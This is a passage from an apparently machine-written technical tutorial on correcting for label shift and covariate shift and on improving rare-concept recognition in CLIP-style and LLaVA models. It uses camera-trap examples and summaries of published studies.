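We should also monitor the histogram of top scores. If photos of geese start to arrive and the model labels half of them ducks and half swans, the histogram of answers may hardly change, but more photos will probably have a low top score.

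### When to stop correcting and label a sample

An alarm shows that something has changed but not what, since fog or a new camera can change the model's answers as much as a change in bird numbers can. Before we apply a new correction, we can compare the confusion-matrix estimate with the EM estimate. Under label shift and with good calibration, both should be close to the true share. If one is 70% and the other 50%, and sampling error can't explain the difference, at least one of these assumptions is wrong. It's then better to go back to the last frequencies we checked and label some photos.

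The estimate is also worth checking if no mixture of known ducks and swans reproduces the histogram of scores, or if the estimate depends mainly on two classes that the model can hardly tell apart. The same is true of very large corrections. If the new estimate multiplies the odds of a species by 20, labeling a few dozen images is little work compared with the harm of thousands of wrong answers.

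The labelled photos should be a random sample of recent deployment photos. With 200 of them, the standard error of the share of swans is 3.2 points, and the estimate doesn't depend on any assumption about the kind of shift. In the earlier example, using 200 labels to measure the confusion matrix gave an error of 4.8 points, even with 1,000 additional unlabelled photos. For a single estimate, it is therefore better to label deployment photos and count the birds directly. The confusion matrix is more useful when we need a new estimate every week, because we can reuse it for as long as the birds look the same. We can also use the 200 deployment photos to check whether they still do, by measuring the model's recall again on the 140 or so swans among them.

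## Reweighting images under covariate shift

Under covariate shift, the model's scores need no correction, but its accuracy can still change because deployment may include more of the images that it tends to get wrong. We can estimate the new accuracy by applying importance weights to old labelled images. The weights can also help us fine-tune the model for the new mix of images.

### Estimating accuracy on a new mix of images

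Suppose we have a reference set of 1,000 labelled camera-trap photos, 900 from the day and 100 from the night. The model labels 90% of the day photos and 60% of the night photos correctly, which makes 87% overall. In deployment, half the photos come from the night. We give each reference photo the weight

w(image) = P_deploy(image) / P_reference(image)

The weight is 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 for a day photo and 0.5/0.1 = 5 for a night photo. The 810 correct day photos then count as 450 and the 60 correct night photos as 300, so the estimated accuracy is 750/1,000, or 75%.

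The general formula is

average loss in deployment = average over the reference distribution of w(image) × loss(image, label)

The loss can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, or it can be the quantity that training minimises. The formula works because multiplying P_reference(image) by the weight gives P_deploy(image). It needs the covariate shift assumption, since otherwise the same image could have a different expected loss in deployment. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, credit Shimodaira (2000) with the case for using such weights in training when a model is too simple to be right everywhere. For such a model, the weights determine which mistakes matter most.

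Weighting makes the estimate less precise, because half of it now rests on 100 night photos. The effective sample size measures this loss:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² / 2,778 = 360

The 75% estimate has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, compared with about 1.4 for an estimate from 1,000 randomly chosen deployment photos. Labelling another 100 night photos would reduce the error to 1.8 points, but adding day photos, however many, would not bring it below 2.4.

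The weights can also change which model we choose. A second model gets 86% of day photos and 74% of night photos right. It scores 84.8% on the reference set, about 2 points below the first model, but in deployment it would score 80%, 5 points above the first.

### Estimating the weights with a classifier

We usually don't have two neat groups of photos with known proportions. But we can train a classifier to tell reference images from deployment images, which requires no class labels. If it gives an image a probability d of coming from deployment, the weight is

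w(image) = d / (1 − d) × (number of reference images / number of deployment images)

With 1,000 images from each source, the reference set has 100 night photos and the deployment set has 500. A good classifier therefore gives a night photo a d of 500/600, and the formula returns 5.

The classifier must be well calibrated, especially when d is near 100%. If d is 99.9% instead of 99%, the weight rises from 99 to 999. We should also compute the weights on images that the classifier didn't see in training, because a large network may memorise the reference images and give them all a d close to zero. As a simple check, the weights should average about 1 over the reference set.

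CLIP can supply weights without a separate classifier. An ideal contrastive score is the logarithm of P(image given text)/P(image) plus a constant, so we can describe the deployment in a prompt and use

w(image) ∝ exp(a × similarity of image and prompt)

where a is CLIP's scaling constant. Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator*, used the prompts "A photo of food", "A photo of pets" and "A photo of flowers" to weight the training of new CLIP models on about 12 million pairs. Each weighted model did better on its subject than a model trained without weights. For pets, the gain was 2 to 8 points of accuracy after four to six passes through the data.

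Uchiyama and colleagues reduced a from almost 100 to 10 to avoid numerical overflow. An image whose similarity is 0.1 higher would get 22,000 times the weight with a at 100, but gets 2.7 times the weight with a at 10. They expect a larger constant to work even better, but it would also concentrate training on a small share of the images. A prompt describes a deployment only crudely. "A photo of pets" doesn't specify how many of the photos are blurry, so comparing the reference set with actual deployment images is better for estimating accuracy.

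### Missing images and extreme weights

Reweighting can't make up for images missing from the reference set. Suppose 20% of deployment photos come from thermal cameras and the reference set has none. The weighted estimate of 75% then describes only the other 80% of photos. Overall accuracy could be anywhere from 60%, if the model gets every thermal photo wrong, to 80%, if it gets them all right. We can't detect this problem from the weights on the reference photos. We have to look for deployment images that the classifier assigns to deployment with near certainty and that have no counterpart in the reference set. We can then label some of these separately.

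Having only a few matching images is not much better than having none. If only 10 of the 1,000 reference photos were taken at night, each would get a weight of 50. The effective sample size would be 40, and the standard error would be 7.8 points.

The usual remedies are clipping, which caps the weights, and tempering, which raises them to a power below 1. Both make the estimate steadier but bias it towards the accuracy on the reference set. The table shows this for the original 900 day and 100 night photos, after rescaling the weights to average 1.

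| Weights | Estimated accuracy | Bias (points) | Standard error (points) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 12 | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| Tempered with power 0.5 | 82.5% | 7.5 | 1.4 | 800 |
| Clipped at 3 | 78.8% | 3.8 | 1.9 | 543 |
| Full | 75% | 0 | 2.5 | 360 |

Full weights are best here, because the bias from softening them is larger than the error it removes. With only 10 night photos, capping the weights at 20 gives an estimate of 81%. The cap reduces the standard error from 7.8 to 4.5 points but adds 6 points of bias, so the combined error stays at 7.8. We also can't measure the bias from the data, whereas we can use the standard error to judge how uncertain the unclipped estimate is.

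Theory is little help in setting the cap. *Optimal Neural Estimation for High-Dimensional Nonparametric Regression under Multisource Covariate Shift* (2026) proves that a cap of (1 + σ)√(12 log(eN)) removes almost no weight on average, where N is the sample size and σ measures the spread of the weights. The proof requires the tail of the weights to thin out as fast as a bell curve's. For the set with 10 night photos, this cap would be at least 57, which is higher than the largest weight, so it would change nothing.

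### The choice of embedding

The domain classifier usually works on embeddings rather than pixels, so the weights depend on what the embedding contains. Suppose the new cameras print a logo in the corner of every photo. If the embedding encodes the logo, the classifier can separate the two sets perfectly, and all reference photos get weights near zero. The logo is unrelated to which animal is in the photo, so it should not affect the weights.

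Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, calculate how much weighting by such irrelevant differences increases a model's error in a simplified setting. Each feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in training, and its density slopes up or down in deployment. Weighting by an irrelevant feature with slope τ multiplies the leading term of the model's excess error by 1 + τ²/3. This factor is 1.27 for a slope of 0.9, and 11 for ten such features together. The effective sample size shrinks by the same factor, even if we know the weights exactly.

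To address this, they learn a small set of features that predict the label and estimate the weights from these alone. They tested this on an artificial dataset of two interlocking half-moons, mapped into a higher-dimensional space with a random matrix. Accuracy was 84.8% without weights, 91.1% with weights estimated from the learned features, and 81.6% with weights estimated from all the dimensions. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, also recommend reducing the number of dimensions first, because it can raise the effective sample size.

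But an embedding can also leave out too much. If it doesn't encode brightness, day and night photos get the same weight and the estimate stays at 87%. We can test for this by computing the weights with two or three embeddings and comparing the resulting estimates. If they differ by much more than their standard errors, the weights aren't reliable enough to use without labelling some deployment photos.

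Weighting can also help less when a network already has good features. Jiao and colleagues tested their method on photos of ten kinds of object from four sources, such as Amazon product pictures and webcam images. When the networks were trained from scratch, the method did better than all ten alternatives on every source. With pretrained networks, it did worse than all ten on three of the four sources. On the Amazon pictures, it reached 85.9%, compared with 95.8% for ordinary training without adaptation. The methods differ in more than how they weight images, so we can't attribute these results to weighting alone, and none of the networks was a vision-language model. Still, anyone testing weighting on a pretrained model should compare it with ordinary fine-tuning.

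### Why the weights can fade during training

Weights influence training only if the model has to choose between mistakes. A large network can often fit every training image, so it doesn't have to choose. Byrd and Lipton tested this by training networks to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 small photos, with the weight of one class up to 256 times that of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how often the networks answered "dog". After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relation to the answers. Networks with different weights agreed about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point.

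The experiment used class weights, so strictly speaking it concerns label shift, but the explanation also applies to image weights. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, point out that giving an image a weight of 5 is equivalent to including it five times. If a linear classifier can separate the classes, long training leads it to the boundary farthest from the nearest images on each side. Adding copies of an image doesn't change that boundary. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, formally explain the same effect in deep networks.

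Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the shape of the usual loss function. If z is the margin by which the model favours the correct label, the cross-entropy loss is close to e^(−z) once z is large. A weight of 5 turns this into 5e^(−z), which is about e^(−(z − 1.6)), so the weighted image needs a margin 1.6 higher to reach the same loss. This difference matters at first but becomes negligible as training pushes the margins higher. With a loss of 1/z, the weighted image would need a margin five times as high, so the weight would still matter however long we train.

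They tested losses of this second kind on an unbalanced set of small photos and on a set of celebrity portraits with misleading correlations. Accuracy was up to 9% higher than with weighted cross-entropy. Based on their theory for linear classifiers, they recommend cubing the weights, which is the opposite of tempering. However, the theory assumes known class frequencies, and cubing weights from a domain classifier would also magnify that classifier's errors.

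There is hardly any direct evidence on fading under covariate shift. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, a 2025 student project, reports little difference in test accuracy across three experiments but notes that its data may have been unsuitable.

Fine-tuning usually stops long before the weights lose all their effect. Byrd and Lipton note that people typically fine-tune the language model BERT for three or four passes over the data, whereas its answers took more than 100 passes to settle when the weights were extreme. They also found that L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, preserves some of the weights' effect, while dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, doesn't. We can't infer from either result how much regularisation a given set of weights requires. It therefore makes sense to fine-tune briefly and choose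 the stopping point by weighted accuracy on held-out images.

Removing images is another option. In the same experiments, networks trained on fewer cats or fewer dogs did change their answers, and weighting the images did not cancel the change. To prepare for a deployment with more night photos, we could therefore drop some day photos, though this discards information. Adding new labelled night photos would be better, since they give the model more examples that it has to fit.

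### When the pretraining data are closed

Users of commercial models can't compare their photos with the pretraining data, but the formula works with any labelled reference set, as long as it covers the deployment images and the correct labels follow the same rule in both. They can run the finished model on a labelled validation set and weight the results, regardless of how the model came to make its mistakes.

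The weights depend only on the images, so we can compute them with an open model's embeddings even if the model we are testing returns only text. For a generative model, we can replace accuracy with any score for a single answer, such as whether a caption mentions an object that isn't in the image.

Weighting the validation set has practical advantages over weighting the pretraining data, even when the pretraining data are open. It requires no retraining, so the effect of the weights can't fade during training, and we can choose the reference images ourselves. For example, if we expect the share of night photos to vary between deployments, we can collect equal numbers of day and night photos. Neither group's weight can then exceed 2, and the effective sample size never falls below half the number of photos.

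### Does broad pretraining make covariate shift negligible?

If CLIP's varied pretraining images covered most deployments, as Han and colleagues argue, we could mostly ignore changes in the mix of images.

There is good evidence that diverse training images make CLIP more robust. Most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the same test, but OpenAI's CLIP models lose only about 6. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) investigates why. The researchers recovered the original Flickr captions for 463,622 ImageNet photos, then trained one model on the photos with their captions and another on the same photos with their class labels. The model trained with captions was no more robust than the one trained with labels. The paper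 concludes that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its more diverse images.

In *Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners*, Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022) qualify this conclusion. They turned captions into class labels by searching them for class names, then trained ordinary classifiers on the result. On two of their data sources, these classifiers were sometimes more robust than CLIP models trained on the same data, but on Flickr data they were always less robust. The training method and caption filtering therefore also matter, but this doesn't contradict the finding that CLIP benefits from varied images.

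For deployment, it matters whether CLIP stays accurate on kinds of images that were rare or absent in its training data. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, first suggested that it largely does. They removed 8.3 million images from a set of 201 million, so that no remaining image was more similar to a test set of sketches than ImageNet's photos are. CLIP's accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet model with the same accuracy on ordinary photos would be expected to get about 14%.

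In a follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) found that removing the closest matches had still left at least 11 million drawings, paintings and similar images in the data. They labelled 19,000 images by hand, trained classifiers to recognise these kinds of images, and used the classifiers to build a training set of 57 million images that are almost all ordinary photos. They also cleaned the test sets so that each contains only one kind of image. The table shows the average accuracy of CLIP models trained on sets of this size.

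| Training images | Accuracy on photos | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photos only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photos, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

A model trained without renditions loses more than half its accuracy on them, although it is slightly more accurate on photos. The true effect may be larger, because the classifiers had a target precision of 98% and could have let through up to about a million unsuitable images. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images, so more photos alone did not make up for the missing renditions. We don't know whether this still holds for billions of images, but the result is strong evidence that CLIP does well on drawings largely because its training data included them.

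Broad pretraining protects against covariate shift only as far as it includes images like those in deployment. Web training data contains many sketches, but it may contain few thermal images or photos from inside a factory. Even for sketches, the number of similar training images matters. In 2023 experiments by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, a CLIP model recognised 69% of the sketches with near-copies in its training data, but only 35% of those with no close match.

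Newer contrastive models still struggle with some changes that would be common in practice. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tested several models, including a version of SigLIP 2 that was right 64.9% of the time when backgrounds varied, but only 30.5% when the viewpoint changed and 36.4% when the scale changed. The best viewpoint result among the models listed was 36.7%, from a model trained on 5 billion filtered pairs. Some of these drops may occur because objects are harder to identify from unusual angles, regardless of what the model has seen. Whatever the cause, a deployment with more unusual angles will have more errors, and accuracy on an unweighted test set won't reflect the increase.

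Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Madry (2024) found in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* that pretraining helps a model generalize to new kinds of images but doesn't correct for biases in the fine-tuning data. If nearly all the foxes in our fine-tuning set appear at night, for example, the model may come to treat darkness as evidence of a fox. Cohen-Wang et al. suggest relying on pretraining for variety and fine-tuning on a small, carefully balanced dataset. For camera traps, this could mean a few hundred photos with each species shown equally often by day and by night.

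## Improving recognition of rare concepts

Changing the prior helps only if a model's scores already separate the rare class from the classes it is confused with. Suppose two models label 100 photos of swans and 100 photos of ducks. The first can tell the birds apart but is biased towards ducks. The second never learned the difference, so its scores vary for reasons unrelated to the bird. The table shows how many photos each model labels correctly as we multiply the odds of swan by increasing factors (the numbers are invented).

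| Odds of swan multiplied by | First model: swans right | Ducks right | Total | Second model: swans right | Ducks right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 98 | 162 | 5 | 95 | 100 |
| 3 | 79 | 95 | 174 | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| 9 | 89 | 89 | 178 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 81 | 98 | 64 | 162 | 95 | 5 | 100 |

The best factor gives the first model 16 more right answers. The second model gets 100 right whatever factor we use, because for every extra swan it recognises, it recognises one fewer duck.

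### Checking whether rescoring can still help

To find out which case we have, we can take a few dozen labelled photos of each bird and subtract the duck score from the swan score for each photo. We then pair every swan photo with every duck photo. The AUC is the share of pairs in which the swan photo has the larger difference, and it is about 96% for the first model and 50% for the second. Changing the prior doesn't affect the AUC. With 30 photos of each bird, its standard error is about 7.5 points when the AUC is near 50%.

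If there are many classes, we can repeat this for the rare class and each class that the model confuses it with. We should use the difference between the two scores rather than the softmax probability, because a high score for a third class lowers the probability of both. Rescoring can help only a little when the AUC is 75%. If the differences follow normal distributions of equal variance, one for each class, even the best constant classifies only about 68% of a balanced sample correctly.

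A low AUC doesn't show where the problem is. In a contrastive model, the image embeddings may separate the birds well while the embedding of the word "swan" points in the wrong direction. We can test this by training a linear classifier on the image embeddings of some of the labelled photos. The classifier computes each class score as a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding. If it separates the birds in the remaining photos, a better name or a new classifier may be enough. If it fails, the image embeddings may lack the information, or we may have trained on too few photos.

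### Using a more common name

CLIP models get 60–80% of ImageNet photos right, but *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (Parashar, Lin et al., 2024) reports accuracy below 10% on more than ten classes, such as the night snake. Some rare classes have a more common name. For example, LAION's captions contain "ATM" ten times as often as "cash machine", so a model has had more chances to learn what "ATM" refers to.

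Parashar and colleagues turn this into a procedure that needs no training:

1. Ask a language model for other names for each class.
2. Discard any name whose text embedding is closer to another class. "Big cat", for instance, is a poor name for a tiger if "tabby cat" is also on the list.
3. Count how often each remaining name occurs in the training captions.
4. Use the most frequent one in the prompt.

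On nine datasets, this method raised the average accuracy of an OpenCLIP model, an open version of CLIP, from 62.7% to 65.8%. The gain was 8.6 points on flowers but only 0.7 on ImageNet and 0.2 on birds. Without the second step, accuracy on pet photos was 39.9% instead of 88.8%. The language model's answers cost about 10 cents per 1,000 classes.

If the training captions are private, counts from an open dataset may still be useful. Parashar and colleagues used names that are common in LAION to prompt DALL-E 3, an image generator trained on private data. DALL-E 3 drew the plant with white trumpet-shaped flowers correctly from the name "datura", but added thorns that the plant doesn't have when the prompt used "thorn apple". Their examples were hand-picked, so trying several names on a labelled sample is safer.

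### Training a classifier on retrieved images

A better name can't help if the model associates none of a class's names with the right images, so Parashar and colleagues also search the training captions for all the names of each class. They keep up to 500 images per class, choosing those whose captions best match the names. They then train a linear classifier on the embeddings of these images and of the class names, and add its weights to those of the zero-shot classifier.

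For ImageNet, the search took 6 hours, the images needed 25 GB of storage, and training took 2 minutes on one small graphics card. Using 100 images per class instead of 500 lowered average accuracy only from 68.5% to 67.6%.

The table shows accuracy (%) for OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M. "Rare" means the least frequent fifth of the classes in each dataset.

| Classes | Usual names | Most frequent names | Frequent names and classifier |
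|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, common | 64.8 | 65.4 | 67.8 |
| ImageNet, rare | 55.2 | 56.2 | 58.9 |
| Nine datasets, common | 65.7 | 67.8 | 72.5 |
| Nine datasets, rare | 52.5 | 56.9 | 56.0 |

Both methods help rare classes, but neither mainly corrects for rarity. Much of the gain that rare classes get from better names comes from EuroSAT, a satellite image dataset with only two rare classes. Without it, rare classes gain 2.6 points on average and common ones 2.5. The classifier widens the average gap between common and rare classes from 13.2 to 16.5 points.

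Retrieval did not improve accuracy on EuroSAT, partly because it searches the same uneven data that caused the problem. For two kinds of farmland and vegetation in EuroSAT, Parashar and colleagues found at most one image each in LAION. The retrieved satellite images were also much sharper than the test images. A classifier trained on retrieved images alone classified 15.6% of EuroSAT images correctly, compared with 51.5% for the zero-shot model. Including the class names in training only brought accuracy back to 51.5%.

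The image-only classifier did much better than the zero-shot model on three of the other eight datasets, raising accuracy from 68.0% to 78.0% on flowers, from 63.8% to 73.1% on birds and from 16.7% to 33.1% on aircraft. It did slightly worse on the remaining five, including ImageNet. OpenCLIP's image embeddings for flowers, birds and aircraft therefore already contained useful differences between classes that classifying by class name missed. For a deployment with its own cameras, a hundred labelled photos per species from those cameras should work better than web images, because they avoid the mismatch that caused the failure on EuroSAT.

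### Balancing the pretraining data

If the embedding itself is poor, we need to change the image network's training data. The simplest way during pretraining is to cap the number of captions per concept. *Demystifying CLIP Data* (2023) rebuilt OpenAI's undisclosed data collection this way and called the result MetaCLIP. The method matches web captions against a list of 500,000 words and phrases, then keeps about 20,000 matches for each entry with more than that.

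According to *Demystifying CLIP Data*, the 16,000 entries that exceed the cap account for about 95% of all matches. Capping them raises the share of the other entries from about 5% of matches to roughly 45%. If ducks have 900,000 captions and swans have 5,000, a cap of 20,000 reduces the ratio from 180 to 4.

In the paper's comparison using the same number of training steps, balancing improved ImageNet accuracy about as much as the initial matching of captions to the list. MetaCLIP reached 70.8% on ImageNet and OpenAI's CLIP reached 68.3%, but the cap can't explain that difference because OpenAI used one too.

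Parashar and colleagues point out that the capped data are still very uneven. The average entry has about 1,200 images, and more than half have fewer than 50. The list also has separate entries for "sneaker" and "running shoes", so the same kind of shoe can fill two quotas. A photo selected for its keyboard often shows a mouse too.

MetaCLIP 2, the 2025 successor, extends the recipe to data from around the world. Smaller languages need a lower cap than larger ones. In a language with a hundredth as many captions, there would be 9,000 for ducks and 50 for swans. Both counts are below a cap of 20,000, so their ratio would stay at 180.

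*Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-Training* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) groups the training images by appearance and samples from each group in proportion to its size raised to the power 0.2. A group of a million images therefore supplies only about 4 times as many examples as a group of a thousand, instead of 1,000 times as many. The method draws a new sample for each pass through the data and repeats images from small groups, so it can give rare concepts more training, which a cap can't do.

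The table compares this with training on a fixed random half of the data. Both CLIP models saw the same number of examples from a set of 130 million pairs, and the scores are percentages.

| Sampling | ImageNet | *Let It Wag!* (rare concepts) | Birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed random half | 64.5 | 35.5 | 50.7 | 83.7 |
| By group, redrawn each pass | 69.2 | 46.5 | 65.2 | 74.7 |

Most of the 11-point gain on *Let It Wag!* comes from the group sizes, which raised accuracy to 43.7% even without redrawing. Grouping the images took about 24 GPU-hours, and training took another 95.

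Liang and colleagues report that frequent ImageNet classes lost almost no accuracy. Accuracy on cars, however, dropped by 9 points. A likely reason is that the method discards a large share of the many car photos in web data, while telling car models apart takes many examples. Any user who needs fine distinctions within a common subject, such as a shop that sells hundreds of similar shoes, could see a similar drop.

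The choice of exponent seems less important than avoiding random sampling. In short training runs, accuracy on *Let It Wag!* was 20.2% with an exponent of 0.2, 19.5% with equal group sizes and 13.4% with random sampling. The difference between the first two is too small to show that some imbalance is better than none.

Another approach changes the captions rather than the images. Liang and colleagues mention CLIPF, which shortens captions during training according to word frequency. If it drops common words such as "photo" more often than rarer ones such as "swan", each shortened caption contains more information about the image. But CLIPF adds no images of swans, so it will probably help less when the model has seen very few of them.

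For concepts that the training data barely contain, collecting new images by name can be more effective. *Using Knowledge Graphs to harvest datasets for efficient CLIP model training* (2025) did this with knowledge graphs, which are databases of things and the relations between them. A CLIP model trained on the resulting 33 million images recognised 26.1% of photos in a test with 10,000 species, compared with 12.6% for a model of the same size trained on 1.4 billion web images. But the first model did worse on the ImageNet classes that aren't living things, scoring 57.9% against 69.1%. A specialised collection therefore suits a wildlife project but is a poor replacement for general training.

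### Rebalancing instruction data

Generative models such as LLaVA go through a second stage of training, on images paired with questions and answers. These data are uneven too. Song, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *From Head to Tail*, measured four kinds of frequency in LLaVA-1.5's instruction data:

- nouns in the text
- objects that a detector confirms are in the image
- pairs of objects that appear in the same image
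- ways of asking a question.

Averaged over the four counts, 97% of the items accounted for only 14% of the training examples. An example can be common by one count and rare by another, as when a photo shows a common pair of objects but its question takes a rare form.

Adaptive Data Refinement first thins out the common items. It draws each item in an example with probability τ/N, where N is the number of examples that contain the item and τ is a threshold, and keeps the example if it draws enough items. Its threshold for nouns is 120, so a noun that appears in 12,000 examples has a 1% chance of being drawn, while one that appears in 60 is always drawn. A photo of a duck is therefore more likely to stay in the data if it also shows a swan.

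The second step adds examples for rare items. If τ/N is at least 1, the method makes one or two new versions of the example. An image generator changes the style of the photo but keeps its main objects, a captioning model describes the result, and a language model turns the description into a conversation. The method also rewrites some existing conversations with rare synonyms, which teaches the model the rare names, whereas Parashar and colleagues avoid them.

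LLaVA-1.5's average score across eleven benchmarks rose by a relative 4.36% (about 2.6 points for a score of 60) without more training data. Song and colleagues also report a clear improvement on the rarest 30% of concepts.

Part of the gain may come from the captions, since a model trained on another model's descriptions can improve for reasons unrelated to frequency. Restyled photos also add little information about how a rare object looks from other angles. There is also reason to test the result on real images, because Qu and Xie's attempt to fix unusual combinations with edited photos helped only on photos edited the same way.

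### Fine-tuning on uneven data

Fine-tuning on data with uneven class frequencies can reduce accuracy on rare classes. *Adapting Multi-Modal Large Language Model to Concept Drift from Pre-training Onwards* (Yang, Lu and Yu, 2025) compares several methods on ImageNet-LT, a subset of ImageNet with between 5 and 1,280 training images per class. The table gives accuracy (%) by the number of training images per class for four methods, all starting from the same kind of pretrained CLIP model.

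| Training on ImageNet-LT | Over 100 images | 20–100 images | Under 20 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 82.0 | 70.4 | 69.6 |
| Linear classifier | 87.3 | 65.1 | 19.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 83.0 | 65.0 | 39.9 |
| Yang and colleagues' method | 79.5 | 76.5 | 74.1 |

With ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy on the rarest classes falls by 30 points. A wrong prior probably causes some of this loss, because the classes are imbalanced in the training data but equally frequent in the test set. Logit adjustment could correct this part, so it makes sense to check the AUC before retraining.

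Yang and colleagues replace the usual similarity between an embedding and the centre of its class with

2 / [κ(1 − s) + 1]

where s is the cosine similarity and κ is 16 in their best runs. The value is 2 for a perfect match and 0.22 for a similarity of 0.5. The aim is to stop the many images of common classes from pushing the centres of rare classes together, since an image that is far from a centre has little effect on it.

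They also use this formula in pretraining to align images with captions. When they trained a model on ImageNet-LT with the usual cosine similarity, the average image and average caption of a class were 49° apart, compared with 33° after training on balanced data. With the new formula, the angle was 36°. A model trained this way reached 48.9% on the rarest classes, compared with 41.0% for the best earlier methods at the same image resolution. But InstructBLIP, which had already been trained on much larger datasets, generated the captions, and they may account for part of this advantage.

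The theoretical argument for the formula is weaker than the results. The paper plots the formula alongside an exponential function with a constant of 1, which falls slowly as similarity decreases. With CLIP's constant of about 100, the exponential falls far faster than the new formula. Most of the practical benefit comes from using the formula in fine-tuning. It raised overall accuracy from 56.0% to 58.7% when used only in pretraining, 65.1% when used only in fine-tuning, and 69.4% when used in both.

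"Concept drift" usually refers to data that change over time, and Yang and colleagues define their long-tail version as what we have called covariate shift. But ImageNet-LT is a fixed dataset in which only the class frequencies differ between training and test, so their main experiment is closer to label shift. It doesn't test how well the method would work at a lake where the birds change every month.

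### Looking up references at the time of use

Storing examples of rare named entities, such as a particular building or a new product, may be easier than retraining the model. We collect a few labelled photos of each entity and compute their embeddings once. For each new photo, we find the entities whose photos are most similar to it. Adding an entity then takes minutes, and removing one is just as easy.

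If the collection contains 50 photos of ducks and 2 of swans, the closest match to an unclear photo is more likely to be a duck because there are more duck photos to match. Averaging the embeddings for each entity, or storing the same number of photos for each, reduces this bias. The method also relies on the same embeddings as the linear classifier, so it fails if those embeddings don't distinguish the entities.

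A generative model can use the results of such a search without further training. We put the closest reference photos, or short descriptions of the entities, into the prompt and ask the model which one matches. This may help it notice details that the embedding misses, but only if the search finds the right entity. Suppose the search does so for 60% of photos, and the model answers correctly 90% of the time when it does and 15% of the time when it doesn't. Overall accuracy is then 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 15% = 60%, so improving the search would help more than improving the model.

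Descriptions are useful when an entity's name is obscure. In *Light Up the Shadows*, for example, descriptions of an entity's category helped CLIP find rare entities. To test whether references help a model, we can measure its accuracy with retrieved references, with random ones and with none. If random references lower accuracy, incorrectly retrieved ones probably will too.

### Choosing a method by access

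| What we can change | What to try first | If the rare class still ranks poorly |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | More common names, with a category or short description | Reference photos or text in the prompt |
| Embeddings | More common names, then a linear classifier on about 100 images per class, combined with the zero-shot classifier | Another embedding model |
| Fine-tuning | Equal numbers of real photos per class | New photos of the rare class from the deployment |
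| Pretraining | A cap per concept or sampling by group | New images collected by name |

Even with full access to the model, it is worth first trying a new name for the concept, which takes almost no effort, and then a linear classifier, which trains in minutes. New photos probably help most for the concepts that have the fewest, since accuracy tends to rise with the logarithm of the number of photos.

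Most of the measured gains come from CLIP models, and the result for instruction data comes from LLaVA-1.5, released in 2023. A model from 2025 or 2026 may already recognize a concept that these models miss, so we should test the newer model on labelled photos of that concept before collecting more data.

Whether a correction is worth using also depends on how often each class appears in deployment. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, Yang and colleagues' method gains 34.2 points on the rarest classes and loses 3.5 on the most common ones. If a deployment contains only these two groups and all mistakes are equally serious, the method is better overall once the rare classes make up more than about 9% of the photos.
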